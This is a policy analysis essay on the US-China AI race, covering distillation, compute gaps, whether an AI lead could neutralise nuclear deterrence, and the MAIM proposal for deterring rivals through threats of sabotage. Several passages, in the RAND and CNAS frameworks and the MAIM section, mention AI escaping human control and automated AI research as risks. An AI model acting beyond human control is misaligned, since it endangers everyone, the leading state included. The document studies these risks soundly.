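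Distillation is slower than stealing a model but needs no break-in. The follower asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The technique is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict its use for building competitors. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026).

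Sources disagree about how much of China's progress distillation explains. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Reuters quoted an unnamed US official as saying that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several. In talks in July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended it as a standard technique. All of these sources have a stake in the question, and supporting the official's claim would require evidence of how well the Chinese models perform without the distilled data.

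A follower can't distill a model until the leader releases it. If the leader keeps a model to itself for three months and the follower then needs three months to collect its answers and train on them, a follower relying on distillation will be at least six months behind. If Anthropic and OpenAI reserved future models for internal research, distillation would stop working at about the time when a lead might start to matter most.

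Published research spreads faster still. Anthropic's model solved the invariant subspace problem nine days after reading OpenAI's related result. Larger advances have also spread quickly. OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, and in January 2025 DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and a paper describing its training. Researchers who change employers also take unpublished methods with them.

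### The compute gap

Chips are much harder to copy than methods. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest AI data centres in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that it has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit. On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI put this at about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

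The lead formula converts that percentage into time. According to Epoch AI, the record for the largest site was 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 and has doubled every seven months since. Horinger's capacity in November 2026 was therefore about equal to the record 27 months earlier. Over 27 months, the record grows by a factor of 2^(27/7), or a little over 14, which matches the 7%. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. The record had passed that level by February 2025, so the site would then be about three years behind.

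One site can't represent a whole country, but Huawei's chip output supports the same conclusion. Its main constraint is high-bandwidth memory, which supplies AI chips with data. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two gives Nvidia roughly 200 times Huawei's total computing power in 2026 and 100 times in 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

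These figures cover new Huawei chips and leave out the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies buy, smuggle or rent abroad, so American policy could change the gap quickly. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations, calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would provide more computing power than China could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years.

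Compute also limits what a thief gains from stolen weights. Suppose a follower steals a model that can do AI research and runs it on 7% as many chips as the leader has. If λ is 0.5, the follower does research at about 26% of the leader's speed (the square root of 0.07). If the leader's capability doubled every month, the follower's would double about every four months. Six months after the theft, the leader's model would be about 20 times as capable as the follower's, unless the follower had stolen a newer model.

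### How many months ahead the United States is

In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) reported the same month that Chinese executives were playing down the prospect of overtaking the United States. The table applies the lead formula to Epoch AI's range.

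| Lead | Capability doubles every 12 months | Every 6 months | Every 3 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 16 |
| 7 months | 1.5 | 2.2 | 5 | 128 |
| 14 months | 2.2 | 5 | 25 | about 16,000 |

Uncertainty about the lead hardly matters if the doubling time is a year, because the factor is small in every row, but it matters a great deal if the doubling time is a month. Analysts who expect an intelligence explosion therefore need a much better estimate of the lead than anyone has published.

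Seven months probably understates the lead that matters in such a scenario, because it excludes the stronger models that American companies haven't released. Chinese companies may also have unreleased models, but they have less computing power to train them. The choice of test also makes the estimate uncertain, since the gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3 on FrontierCode depended heavily on the version of the test.

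The lead in models is also much shorter than the 27 months that separate Horinger from the largest American site. Chinese developers have made up the difference with efficient methods, foreign chips, published research and some distillation. If AI takes over AI research, the number of automated researchers a country can run will depend on its chips, and the lead in models could grow towards the lead in compute. If human ideas and slow experiments remain the bottleneck, the lead in models is more likely to stay well under about a year, with each side copying what works for the other.

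## Judging whether a lead would let one state dominate the others

To dominate other states, a state that leads in AI would have to turn better AI into better weapons or a much bigger economy, use these to neutralise its rivals' nuclear weapons, and then keep its dominance permanently. The claim that the first state to build superintelligence will dominate the rest is true only if every step succeeds. Most of the debate is about nuclear weapons, because they let weak states resist strong ones. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) call deterrence the most important element of the race, ahead of AGI itself. They argue that the winner won't rule the world if deterrence survives, and that everyone is in danger, whoever wins, if it doesn't.

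### The claim at its strongest

In his 2024 essay Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner starts from the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition had roughly as many troops and tanks, yet it destroyed the Iraqi army in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and over 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in technologies such as guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms.

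Aschenbrenner supposes that billions of AI scientists and engineers compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that pace, a lead of two or three years in superintelligence would equal 20 or 30 years of weapons development, roughly the gap between the two sides in the Gulf War. Once robots can do physical work, the leader's economy could grow by tens of percent a year, and its factories could make millions of interceptors and billions of drones. He thinks the leader could probably destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, mouse-sized drones would sabotage them, and thousands of interceptors would be available for each remaining missile. He concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow progress, but he doesn't think the leader would need "godlike advances"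 to disarm its rival.

The paper that proposed MAIM is just as emphatic when it compares the leader to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

Neither Iraq nor the Aztecs had nuclear weapons. The Gulf War comparison also depends heavily on the length of the lead. If military technology advances ten times as fast as usual, the seven months by which American models lead Chinese ones would be worth about six years, far less than the coalition's lead. Turning seven months into 20 years would require progress about 34 times as fast as usual. Aschenbrenner answers that in a rapid intelligence explosion, a few months could separate roughly human-level AI from something far beyond it. The strongest form of the claim therefore depends on either a lead of years or an intelligence explosion.

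### Finding every submarine and launcher

The fullest reply is James Fearon's *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, a chapter for Kreps and colleagues. Fearon argues that AI would let one state dominate the others only if it gave that state either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence against retaliation, and that neither is likely. In a disarming strike, the attacker must find everything its rival could retaliate with and destroy it all at almost the same moment.

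In a 2026 interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the security analysts Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani explain why submarines are the hardest targets. Searchers would have to cover tens of millions of square miles. Seawater blocks radar, so they would have to rely on sound, but the ocean distorts sound and is itself noisy. Nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. Russia and China also put missiles on trucks, which move often and hide under netting and bridges.

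AI might help by combining faint signals from thousands of sensors. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) describes what a leading state could build. Radar satellites, which work at night and through cloud, would search for mobile launchers and for the wakes that submarines leave on the surface. Other satellites would fire laser pulses, which can reveal submarines as deep as 200 metres in clear weather. Satellites would detect each submarine only briefly, so underwater drones would then have to follow it. Pimpale argues that such projects have been physically possible but too expensive, and that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and manufacture.

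Winter-Levy doubts that drones and sensors could reliably track missile submarines. This would take a very large number of drones, and most can't operate for long. Some sensors would sit in waters where the other side could sabotage them. Navies can also jam signals, or play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. Winter-Levy cites an analysis by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable second-strike force for at least 20 years.

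Forecasting twenty years ahead is risky if AI changes the speed of research. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times as fast from 2030. By 2040 the technology would reach the level otherwise expected in 2130. The last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines would not yet have deployed, but sensing would already be fifty years past the level expected when that submarine retires. The thought experiment leaves out any equally fast progress in making submarines quiet, but it shows how badly a navy could go wrong by planning for the usual pace.

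The United States once had partial success in finding a rival's nuclear weapons. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The United States still couldn't have disarmed the Soviet Union, which also had missiles on land.

A simplified calculation illustrates how hard it is to destroy everything. Suppose that an attacker has a probability p of destroying each of n launch platforms, and that the outcomes are independent. The probability of destroying them all is

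pⁿ

An attacker with a 90% chance of destroying each of four submarines would destroy all four 66% of the time. With a 99% chance against each of 100 platforms, it would destroy them all only 37% of the time, and on average one would survive. According to Winter-Levy, one submarine can carry up to 200 warheads. To be 99% sure of destroying all 100 platforms, the attacker would need a 99.99% chance against each.

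The outcomes wouldn't actually be independent, which could greatly help the attacker. A sensor that exposes one submarine probably exposes the others too. Suppose a new sensor network has a 95% chance of working. If it works, the attacker has a 99.99% chance of destroying each of the 100 platforms, and if it doesn't, the attacker destroys none. The chance of destroying any single platform is then about 95%, but the chance of destroying all 100 is about 94%, compared with less than 1% if the outcomes were independent.

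One breakthrough that works against every target is far more dangerous than steady improvement against each target separately. This is why nuclear states like to have several kinds of launcher, since a sensor that finds submarines may be useless against trucks and aircraft. Links between targets can also help the defender, because the first explosion warns everybody else to launch.

The attacker would also need to know that the figure was 94%. Fearon points out that a disarming strike depends on thousands of uncertain steps and that nobody can rehearse it under real conditions, so even a superintelligence would struggle to estimate its chances. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that claimed certainty about where all of China's nuclear weapons were. In most of the remaining 6% of cases in the example above, the attack destroys nothing and the whole arsenal is available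 for retaliation.

### What the defender can do

Fearon's case rests mainly on countermeasures, and he thinks even a state without AGI would have many. It could multiply decoys, or hide bombs on the seabed, in remote orbits or inside the rival's territory. It could also keep missile submarines in large lakes, such as Baikal in Russia or Qinghai in China, where enemy submarine hunters can't go. Russia has already moved in this direction with Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile defence could stop. Worry about American missile defences was apparently part of the reason.

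Fearon also reports a stronger argument by Edward Geist, who thinks that combining the sensor data needed for a disarming strike may be computationally intractable, however good the computer. That may be true of the general problem, but proofs of intractability usually concern the worst case, and an attacker would only have to solve the case it faced.

Goldstein and Salib mention more desperate measures. A nuclear state could give more officers the authority to launch, or build a "dead hand", a system that fires automatically unless someone keeps cancelling it. It could also threaten to explode a hidden stockpile on its own soil, which might trigger a nuclear winter. These measures would make a disarming strike less attractive but an accidental war more likely, so AI could leave everyone less safe even if it didn't break deterrence.

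Pimpale replies that countermeasures cost money. If AI makes the leader's weapons cheap enough, the defender will spend more on each new silo than the leader spends on defeating it, and will eventually lose the spending contest. This is the best recent argument against Fearon because it doesn't require AI to do anything miraculous.

### A missile shield that need not be perfect

Cost matters most for missile defence, which could intercept the missiles that survived a first strike. Pimpale gives an example in which a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so nobody would build the defence. If AI reduced the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival still paid $1 million for a missile, the defender would have a ten-to-one cost advantage.

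But that is a hundredfold fall in price, and Pimpale forecasts a tenfold fall, which would only make the interceptor as cheap as the missile. Even a tenfold fall looks difficult on Pimpale's evidence, the accounts of the launch companies Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research, administration and sales make up roughly half of spending at one and 70% at the other. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach ten, AI would also have to remove most of the cost of production, which includes materials, welding and assembly. Some of this is possible. A star tracker, which measures which way a satellite is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand, because most of the price pays for research and testing. Defence contractors also have a lot of paperwork. Still, the tenfold figure assumes that AI transforms the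 whole supply chain, including the factories.

Decoys make the cost ratio worse for missile defense. If an interceptor can't distinguish a decoy from a warhead, its price has to be compared with that of the decoy. Fearon adds that hypersonic missiles and weapons launched into partial orbits can change course unpredictably.

The shield must also be extremely reliable. Aschenbrenner's example of an effective one is the defence against Iran's attack on Israel with 300 missiles, of which Israel and its allies reportedly intercepted 99%. If one submarine survived a first strike and fired 200 warheads, each with an independent 1% chance of getting through, two would arrive on average, which might mean losing two cities. The chance of stopping all 200 would be only about 13%. Israel could tolerate a 1% failure rate because the missiles fired at it were not nuclear.

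A first strike and a shield would work better together than either would alone. If the strike left only five warheads, the same shield would have a 95% chance of stopping them all. A cautious nuclear planner should worry about this combination rather than a perfect shield. Fearon replies that bombs needn't travel by missile. Governments fail to keep out drugs despite great efforts, so a small nuclear device might also get through, perhaps hidden in a drug shipment. Pimpale's six requirements for a disarming strike don't include finding bombs that are already in the attacker's country.

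One of those six requirements is political. In the Cold War, fallout from even a flawless first strike would have killed tens of millions of people, which deterred leaders. Pimpale argues that much more accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads and reduce the toll to tens of thousands, which states have accepted in other wars. If so, AI might weaken the taboo against using nuclear weapons before it made a disarming strike possible.

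### Hacking the chain of command

An attacker could try to stop the order to fire the weapons instead of attacking the weapons themselves. Goldstein and Salib note that nobody can hack the American weapons directly because they aren't on a network, but an attacker might get into the systems that transmit launch orders. Fearon thinks that states can make these systems very hard to penetrate, for instance with codes printed on paper that only the sender and receiver hold. He also points out that the damage would be temporary, so the attacker would have to follow up with physical strikes or overthrow the government before the defender repaired its communications.

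Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that even an AGI would have no reliable way past an air gap, a physical separation from other networks. That seems a little too confident, since Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, got into a plant with no internet connection. But the worm took over some machines in one plant, and disarming a nuclear power would mean silencing every commander at once.

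Early warning may be easier to attack. Some states plan to launch their missiles as soon as their sensors detect an attack, before anything has landed. Pimpale suggests that an AI could find flaws that would let an attacker confuse or delay those sensors. Missiles fired from submarines on low trajectories could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes, so a short delay might be enough for them to destroy land-based missiles in their silos. It wouldn't help much against submarines at sea, which can wait until after an attack to launch.

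### New weapons and bigger economies

The possibility that AI could invent new weapons is the hardest part of the claim to test, because nobody can assess a weapon that does not exist yet. Aschenbrenner suggests mosquito-sized drones that could kill everyone in an opposing nation, and new weapons of mass destruction a thousand times more powerful than today's. Winter-Levy also allows that AI might invent unforeseeable ways of finding submarines.

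Sceptics' best argument is that superintelligence would face the same limits as any weapon. Weisiger argues that opponents in a competitive setting learn to act unpredictably, so even a perfect intelligence loses part of the time. A superintelligence playing rock-paper-scissors against someone who chooses at random would win no more often than a child. Weisiger also observes that new weapons provoke countermeasures. In Ukraine, each side has answered the other's drones with jamming and plain netting. Firepower there is so intense that equipment is quickly destroyed, so even an army with highly intelligent machines would depend on how fast its factories could replace them.

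Real wars offer more scope for skill than rock-paper-scissors does. Pruet and colleagues describe plans that contain traps, which are moves that look attractive until one thinks, say, eight steps ahead. If one side's AI can see eight steps ahead and the other's only five, the first can set traps that the second can't detect. A small difference in ability could then produce a sudden jump in results. It is unknown how often such traps decide wars.

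Economic growth is a more predictable route to power. If two economies start out equal and one grows by 30% a year while the other grows by 3%, the first will be about ten times as large after ten years. But Winter-Levy puts the American economy at about 15 times the size of Russia's today, and the United States can't dictate to Russia on matters Russia cares about. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7% of America's population, but its nuclear weapons keep it fairly safe from invasion.

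Fearon compares conflict between major powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, in which the stronger side usually won. Conflict between nuclear powers, he argues, is more like an auction in which each side bids by running a risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can outbid a stronger one if it cares more about what is at stake, as it generally does about its own survival. Greater wealth therefore helps a state very little unless it can end the state's vulnerability to nuclear attack, which again depends on submarines and interceptors.

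A rich leader could still put economic pressure on others without fighting them. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report, models two competing economies that differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they deploy it and how much hardware they own. Across thousands of simulations with different assumptions, either the rival copied the leader and the gap closed, or even a modest early lead grew into extreme economic dominance.

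In Sytsma's model, an intelligence explosion is enough to produce dominance, but so are slower processes. A leader can learn from using its AI widely, or reinvest its profits in more data centres, until followers can no longer catch up. A follower does best when it responds early. The model assumes that AGI can replace human workers perfectly and that nobody loses control of it, both of which favour rapid growth. The model is therefore better evidence that lasting economic dominance is possible than that it is likely, and it doesn't cover what such dominance could achieve against a nuclear power.

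### Turning inventions into armed forces

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no single step in AI capability need be decisive, and they illustrate this with numbered levels. A state at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29, whose AI could design countermeasures almost as good as the leader's weapons. If they are right, the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive advantage only if the others are far behind.

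This undermines the simple claim that crossing a line brings dominance, but not Aschenbrenner's version, in which the gap becomes enormous soon after the line is crossed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that AI that keeps finding better training algorithms could create such a gap, and they consider the question open. They also grant that a state with very advanced AI would probably dominate a rival that had only today's AI.

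Another objection is that armed forces may be slow to absorb AI. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary interviewed by Pruet and colleagues, compares a force that can't absorb it to a person at a feast with their jaw wired shut. *Against racing to AGI* cites Ding and Dafoe, who doubt that states will quickly turn AI into military dominance, given how earlier general-purpose technologies spread. Armies need large numbers of weapons, and robotics has advanced more slowly than AI. Fearon adds that a brilliant design for a drone swarm still requires factories, and then thousands of decisions about training and organisation on which people have conflicting interests. Karl Mueller, who also contributed to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, expects AGI to take more than a few years to spread through major economies and armed forces.

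These procurement delays affect both sides, but overall they seem to favour the defender. A disarming strike of the kind Pimpale describes would require satellite constellations, fleets of underwater drones and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. The defender could answer with decoys, stricter air gaps and more trucks, most of which use old technology. A rival would also see the satellites going up and have years to respond, or to consider stopping the project by force.

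The two exceptions are cyberattacks and a very fast takeoff. Cyberattacks don't need factories, and Aschenbrenner thinks superhuman hacking could shut down an opponent's armed forces before the new AI had spread widely. A very fast takeoff would shorten the time for countermeasures. Lalwani says it "could really change the calculus" on nuclear deterrence, and both she and Winter-Levy treat it as the main uncertainty in their sceptical position, which assumes that defenders have time to respond.

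Governments may act on the claim that a lead would let one state dominate the others, even if it is false. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) warns that expecting an "overwhelming and enduring first-mover advantage" could drive an all-out race with serious risks for the United States.

### Holding on to dominance

Goldstein and Salib imagine that a state that neutralised a rival's nuclear arsenal could then demand tribute from other countries or annex large parts of the world. To dominate everyone, however, it would have to neutralise the arsenal of every nuclear power that resisted. A strike that disarmed China would leave Russia's weapons in place and give Moscow a strong reason to put them on alert.

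Weisiger doubts that even a reliable nuclear monopoly would make other states obey in everyday disputes, since nuclear powers have often struggled against countries without nuclear weapons. American military superiority wasn't enough to secure obedience in Afghanistan or Iraq. AI propaganda might not help either, because people who suspect that every friendly message comes from an enemy AI may resist harder.

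The counterargument is stronger than Weisiger allows. Occupations fail partly because they need many soldiers, who are expensive and get killed, and because the occupier can't tell who is helping the resistance. Aschenbrenner describes a dictator using millions of robot police, mass surveillance and AI lie detectors to make rebellion at home impossible. The same machines could police a conquered country. Afghanistan is good evidence of what human armies can achieve, but weaker evidence of what robots could, because they don't tire or need to be sent home. The conqueror would first need large numbers of these robots and the ability to control them.

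### Shifts of power short of dominance

A state could gain a great deal from a lead in AI without dominating the others. Goldstein and Salib point out that nuclear threats are credible only when the stakes are very high. The United States didn't threaten a nuclear strike to stop Russia from invading Ukraine, and it couldn't credibly threaten one to stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. In conflicts like these, the side with better conventional forces can usually expect to win. A state that led in AI might therefore win repeated proxy wars while its rivals' homelands stayed safe, and if the United States lost the race, it would lose much of its influence abroad.

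Fearon is less alarmed about conventional war, but doesn't dismiss the risk. Drones helped Azerbaijan take Nagorno-Karabakh, and better targeting might help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. An AI that could block an enemy's hacking while crippling its communications might bring large gains for a short time. Fearon guesses that AI will favour the defence once both sides have it, because attackers have to cross open ground and will be easier to see and hit. He worries more about terrorists using AI to make biological or chemical weapons.

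Two frameworks try to cover this middle ground. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, gave a Senate subcommittee a list that RAND had drawn up:

1. A "wonder weapon" might suddenly give its owner a large advantage. Mitre's example is a cyberattack that completely disables the enemy's ability to strike back in cyberspace.
2. AGI might shift the balance of power more gradually, by changing what makes economies and armed forces strong.
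3. It might help people without expertise to make weapons of mass destruction.
4. It might become an actor in its own right, beyond human control.
5. The race to build it might cause instability, including war.

Only the first resembles Aschenbrenner's argument, and Mitre's example stops well short of nuclear disarmament. On the second, Mitre says that adopting a technology has historically mattered more than inventing it, so the first country to build AGI may not gain the most.

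*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), examines the United States and China and concludes that building AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". The state would have to apply AGI to particular tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and such attempts would sometimes fail. CNAS identifies five mechanisms by which either country might gain or lose power. The table lists them alongside RAND's and gives the likely effect on the leading state if the arguments about adoption, countermeasures and control are right.

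| CNAS mechanism | Closest RAND problem | Likely effect on the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth and productive capacity | Gradual shift in power | Gain, if it adopts AI widely |
| Influence over the global information environment | None | Gain, unless people stop trusting what they see |
| New military capabilities | Wonder weapon | Gain until rivals find an answer |
| Misalignment or loss of control | AI as an actor in its own right | Loss, perhaps shared by everyone |
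| Downstream political effects | None | Either |

Most claims about dominance cover what the leader's AI could do to rivals but omit the fourth row, which is what that AI could do to the leader itself.

CNAS also divides the future into four phases: both states pursue AGI, one is on the verge of it, only one has it, and both have it. Claims of dominance are about the third phase, and how dangerous that phase is depends on how long it lasts and how suddenly it begins. Pruet and colleagues similarly argue that the state that is behind has a much stronger reason to attack if AI's benefits appear abruptly, whereas if they appear gradually, it loses more by attacking than by waiting.

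CNAS warns that the phases may blur together if nobody can tell when AGI has arrived, and this may already be happening. It defines AGI loosely, as human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. The best American models arguably meet that definition, and the best Chinese models are only months behind. By that standard, the third phase may already have passed without any state dominating the others. CNAS also recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first, which implies that a state that loses the race could still catch up.

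## Judging whether threats of sabotage could deter a rival

A state that expects a rival to use AI to dominate it has a reason to sabotage that AI first. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. Under the regime their 2025 paper calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), no state makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI because each expects its rivals to sabotage the project.

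### Two fears and five rungs

A state that is behind in AI has reason to fear the leader building a superintelligence even if the leader can control it, because other states would then be at the leader's mercy. If the leader loses control, the superintelligence endangers everyone, including countries that had no part in the project and would not have shared its benefits. Before the first atomic test, physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race would accept a risk of 10% or more of losing control if the alternative were falling behind.

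The main development that *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes to deter is an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs do all the research that produces the next AIs. Its example is 10,000 copies of a system that works at 100 times human speed.

Rivals could respond in steps, each more serious than the last:

1. espionage against the developers,
2. covert sabotage, such as stealing the model's weights or quietly spoiling a training run,
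3. open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them,
4. physical attacks on the same targets,
5. wider hostilities, including threats to things that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are probably unnecessary. They also doubt that a state could protect its project in practice. Burying a giant data centre would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Spies could still get in.

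*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that states agree not to seek dominance through AI. Its model is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. The paper also recommends that states tell one another what would provoke each step up in sabotage, build data centres far from cities, keep advanced chips away from terrorists and rogue regimes, and improve their cyberweapons so that they never need missiles. Inspections would distinguish dangerous projects from data centres that only run chatbots. An AI could inspect a facility's code and report only whether the facility complies, which would protect commercial and military secrets.

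### A forecast and a recommendation

The paper describes MAIM both as an existing regime and as one that states should maintain. Its abstract says that MAIM "already describes the strategic picture AI superpowers find themselves in", and a later chapter recommends ways to keep it stable. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, complained that they couldn't tell which claim the paper was making. In a comment under their article, a defender of the paper conceded that the paper could have been clearer. The two claims need separate evidence, because states might well sabotage one another's AI projects and start a war by doing so.

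Oscar Delaney later put numbers on the forecast in a December 2025 review for IAPS. It depends on three claims, each assuming that the ones before it are true:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence (70%).
- China's sabotage delays American AI by at least six months (60%).
- The United States backs down instead of risking a world war (60%).

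Multiplying these gives about 25%. A commenter on the review put the chance that China would use the milder forms of sabotage at 95%, but the chance of direct strikes at only 20%. Much of the disagreement about whether MAIM will happen therefore comes from people having different levels of sabotage in mind.

The deterrence regime may not exist yet. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asks why, apart from export controls, nobody could yet observe threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress. Secrecy might explain the missing sabotage but not the missing threats, because a threat can't deter a rival that hasn't heard of it. AI projects are already vulnerable to sabotage, but a deterrence regime also requires states to collectively recognise their situation, as Hendrycks and colleagues themselves write.

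### A line that both sides recognise

A threat of sabotage can deter a rival only if both sides recognise which step would trigger an attack, the threatening state can tell when the rival is approaching it, and the attack would work. The rival must also believe the threat and expect a better outcome than an attack if it stops.

Nuclear deterrence has a line that is easy to recognise, because a missile launch is unmistakable. Wildeford and Delaney point out that AI development has no equivalent. Whoever is ahead can advance in small steps, none large enough to justify an attack. MIRI adds that a company can get closer to automating AI research without aiming to, since a model that is better at programming is usually better at AI research too. A model can also become more capable after training, when developers give it better tools.

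Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the paper does name a line, the intelligence recursion, and that deterrence doesn't need precise lines. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They never said how destructive the attack would have to be, yet nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. If all other communication fails, a state can use an early act of sabotage to show a rival that it has gone too far.

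A vague line can deter. But a failure of the American grid would be obvious within hours, whereas AI takes over research gradually. People still had a hand in most of Google DeepMind's code changes in October 2026, so nobody would call its research fully autonomous. It would be much less clear whether the research was fully autonomous if people had a hand in only 10% of changes, or if one engineer approved each day's work without reading it. A company could keep that engineer in place indefinitely and claim it hadn't crossed the line.

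A line drawn at "superintelligence" would be far worse than one drawn at an intelligence recursion, which is at least an activity that somebody could witness. Suppose Beijing threatened to sabotage any American project that produced a superintelligence. If the word means AI that beats the best experts in some fields, American companies crossed the line in 2026, and Beijing's failure to respond would make the threat look like a bluff. If it means AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, an American project might cross the line only when its AI could already defeat the attack. And because the Trump administration now calls all AI "super intelligence", officials in Washington could take the threat to cover every data centre in the country. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that threatening sabotage over "vacuous thresholds like 'AGI'" wouldn't work.

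MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Inspectors can count chips, and a state that stops a project at this stage has years to spare. MIRI acknowledges that this would delay useful AI as well as dangerous AI. The largest American data centres are also far bigger than China's, so a limit on size would fall mainly on the United States, which would want a lot in return.

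### Seeing a rival approach the line

Outsiders can estimate a data centre's computing power, as Epoch AI has done for Chinese and American sites, but they can't tell what the chips are doing. Chips that serve customers today could run automated researchers tomorrow, so a rival needs information from inside the company. Hendrycks and colleagues think a competent intelligence service could get it easily, because security at most AI companies is poor.

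Stolen messages may not reveal how far a rival's AI has progressed, though. MIRI notes that developers have failed to predict how good their own next model will be at particular tasks, such as finding flaws in software. A foreign intelligence service relying on the developers' private remarks would probably do worse. Wildeford and Delaney add that a state might hide its data centres or spread the work across many of them.

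The paper proposes inspections as a remedy, which states could demand by threatening sabotage. MIRI calls this circular because the threat depends on states being able to tell when a rival crosses the line, and they would need the inspections to do that. States could avoid this problem by threatening something else, such as assets unrelated to AI, but that is closer to blackmail than to deterrence.

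Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion would probably take months or years to produce superintelligence, which gives rivals time to notice and act. States could begin with spying and accept inspections later, because both sides would prefer this to an all-out race. That sequence seems plausible, and governments would probably not accept intrusive inspections without some pressure. But a government would need those months or years to collect the evidence, believe it, and agree on a response. During the most dangerous period, before inspections began, both sides would be relying on incomplete, stolen information.

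In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr restates the objections that he and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller had made to the MAIM paper. They feared that each side would study the other's AI with near-paranoid intensity, producing "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is fair, but MAIM adds a standing threat to act on what each side thinks it has seen.

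The need to see inside a rival's labs also conflicts with the paper's advice on security. Hendrycks and colleagues want AI companies to protect their weights from terrorists and criminals, but MAIM works better if great powers can still get in. IAPS concludes that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should oppose the highest level of cybersecurity. In principle, a lab could keep out criminal gangs but not Chinese intelligence, though it is hard to imagine an American president defending that policy.

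### What sabotage could achieve

Sabotage seems much more likely to slow a large AI project than to stop it. Developers monitor training closely, and MIRI points out that they can return to the last good version of the model after an attack. The best-known precedent, the Stuxnet worm, probably affected only about 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. AI companies also use different kinds of hardware at many sites, and staff who noticed an attack could stop it from spreading by turning off the power. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

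Hendrycks and Khoja think the targets are much more concentrated. Frontier models need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in very large buildings, and the supply chains for the best chips are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. This is a good argument about training, which still depends heavily on the largest sites, but a weaker one about the recursion they most want to stop. Thousands of automated researchers can run as separate copies in many smaller data centres, though their bigger experiments would still need large ones.

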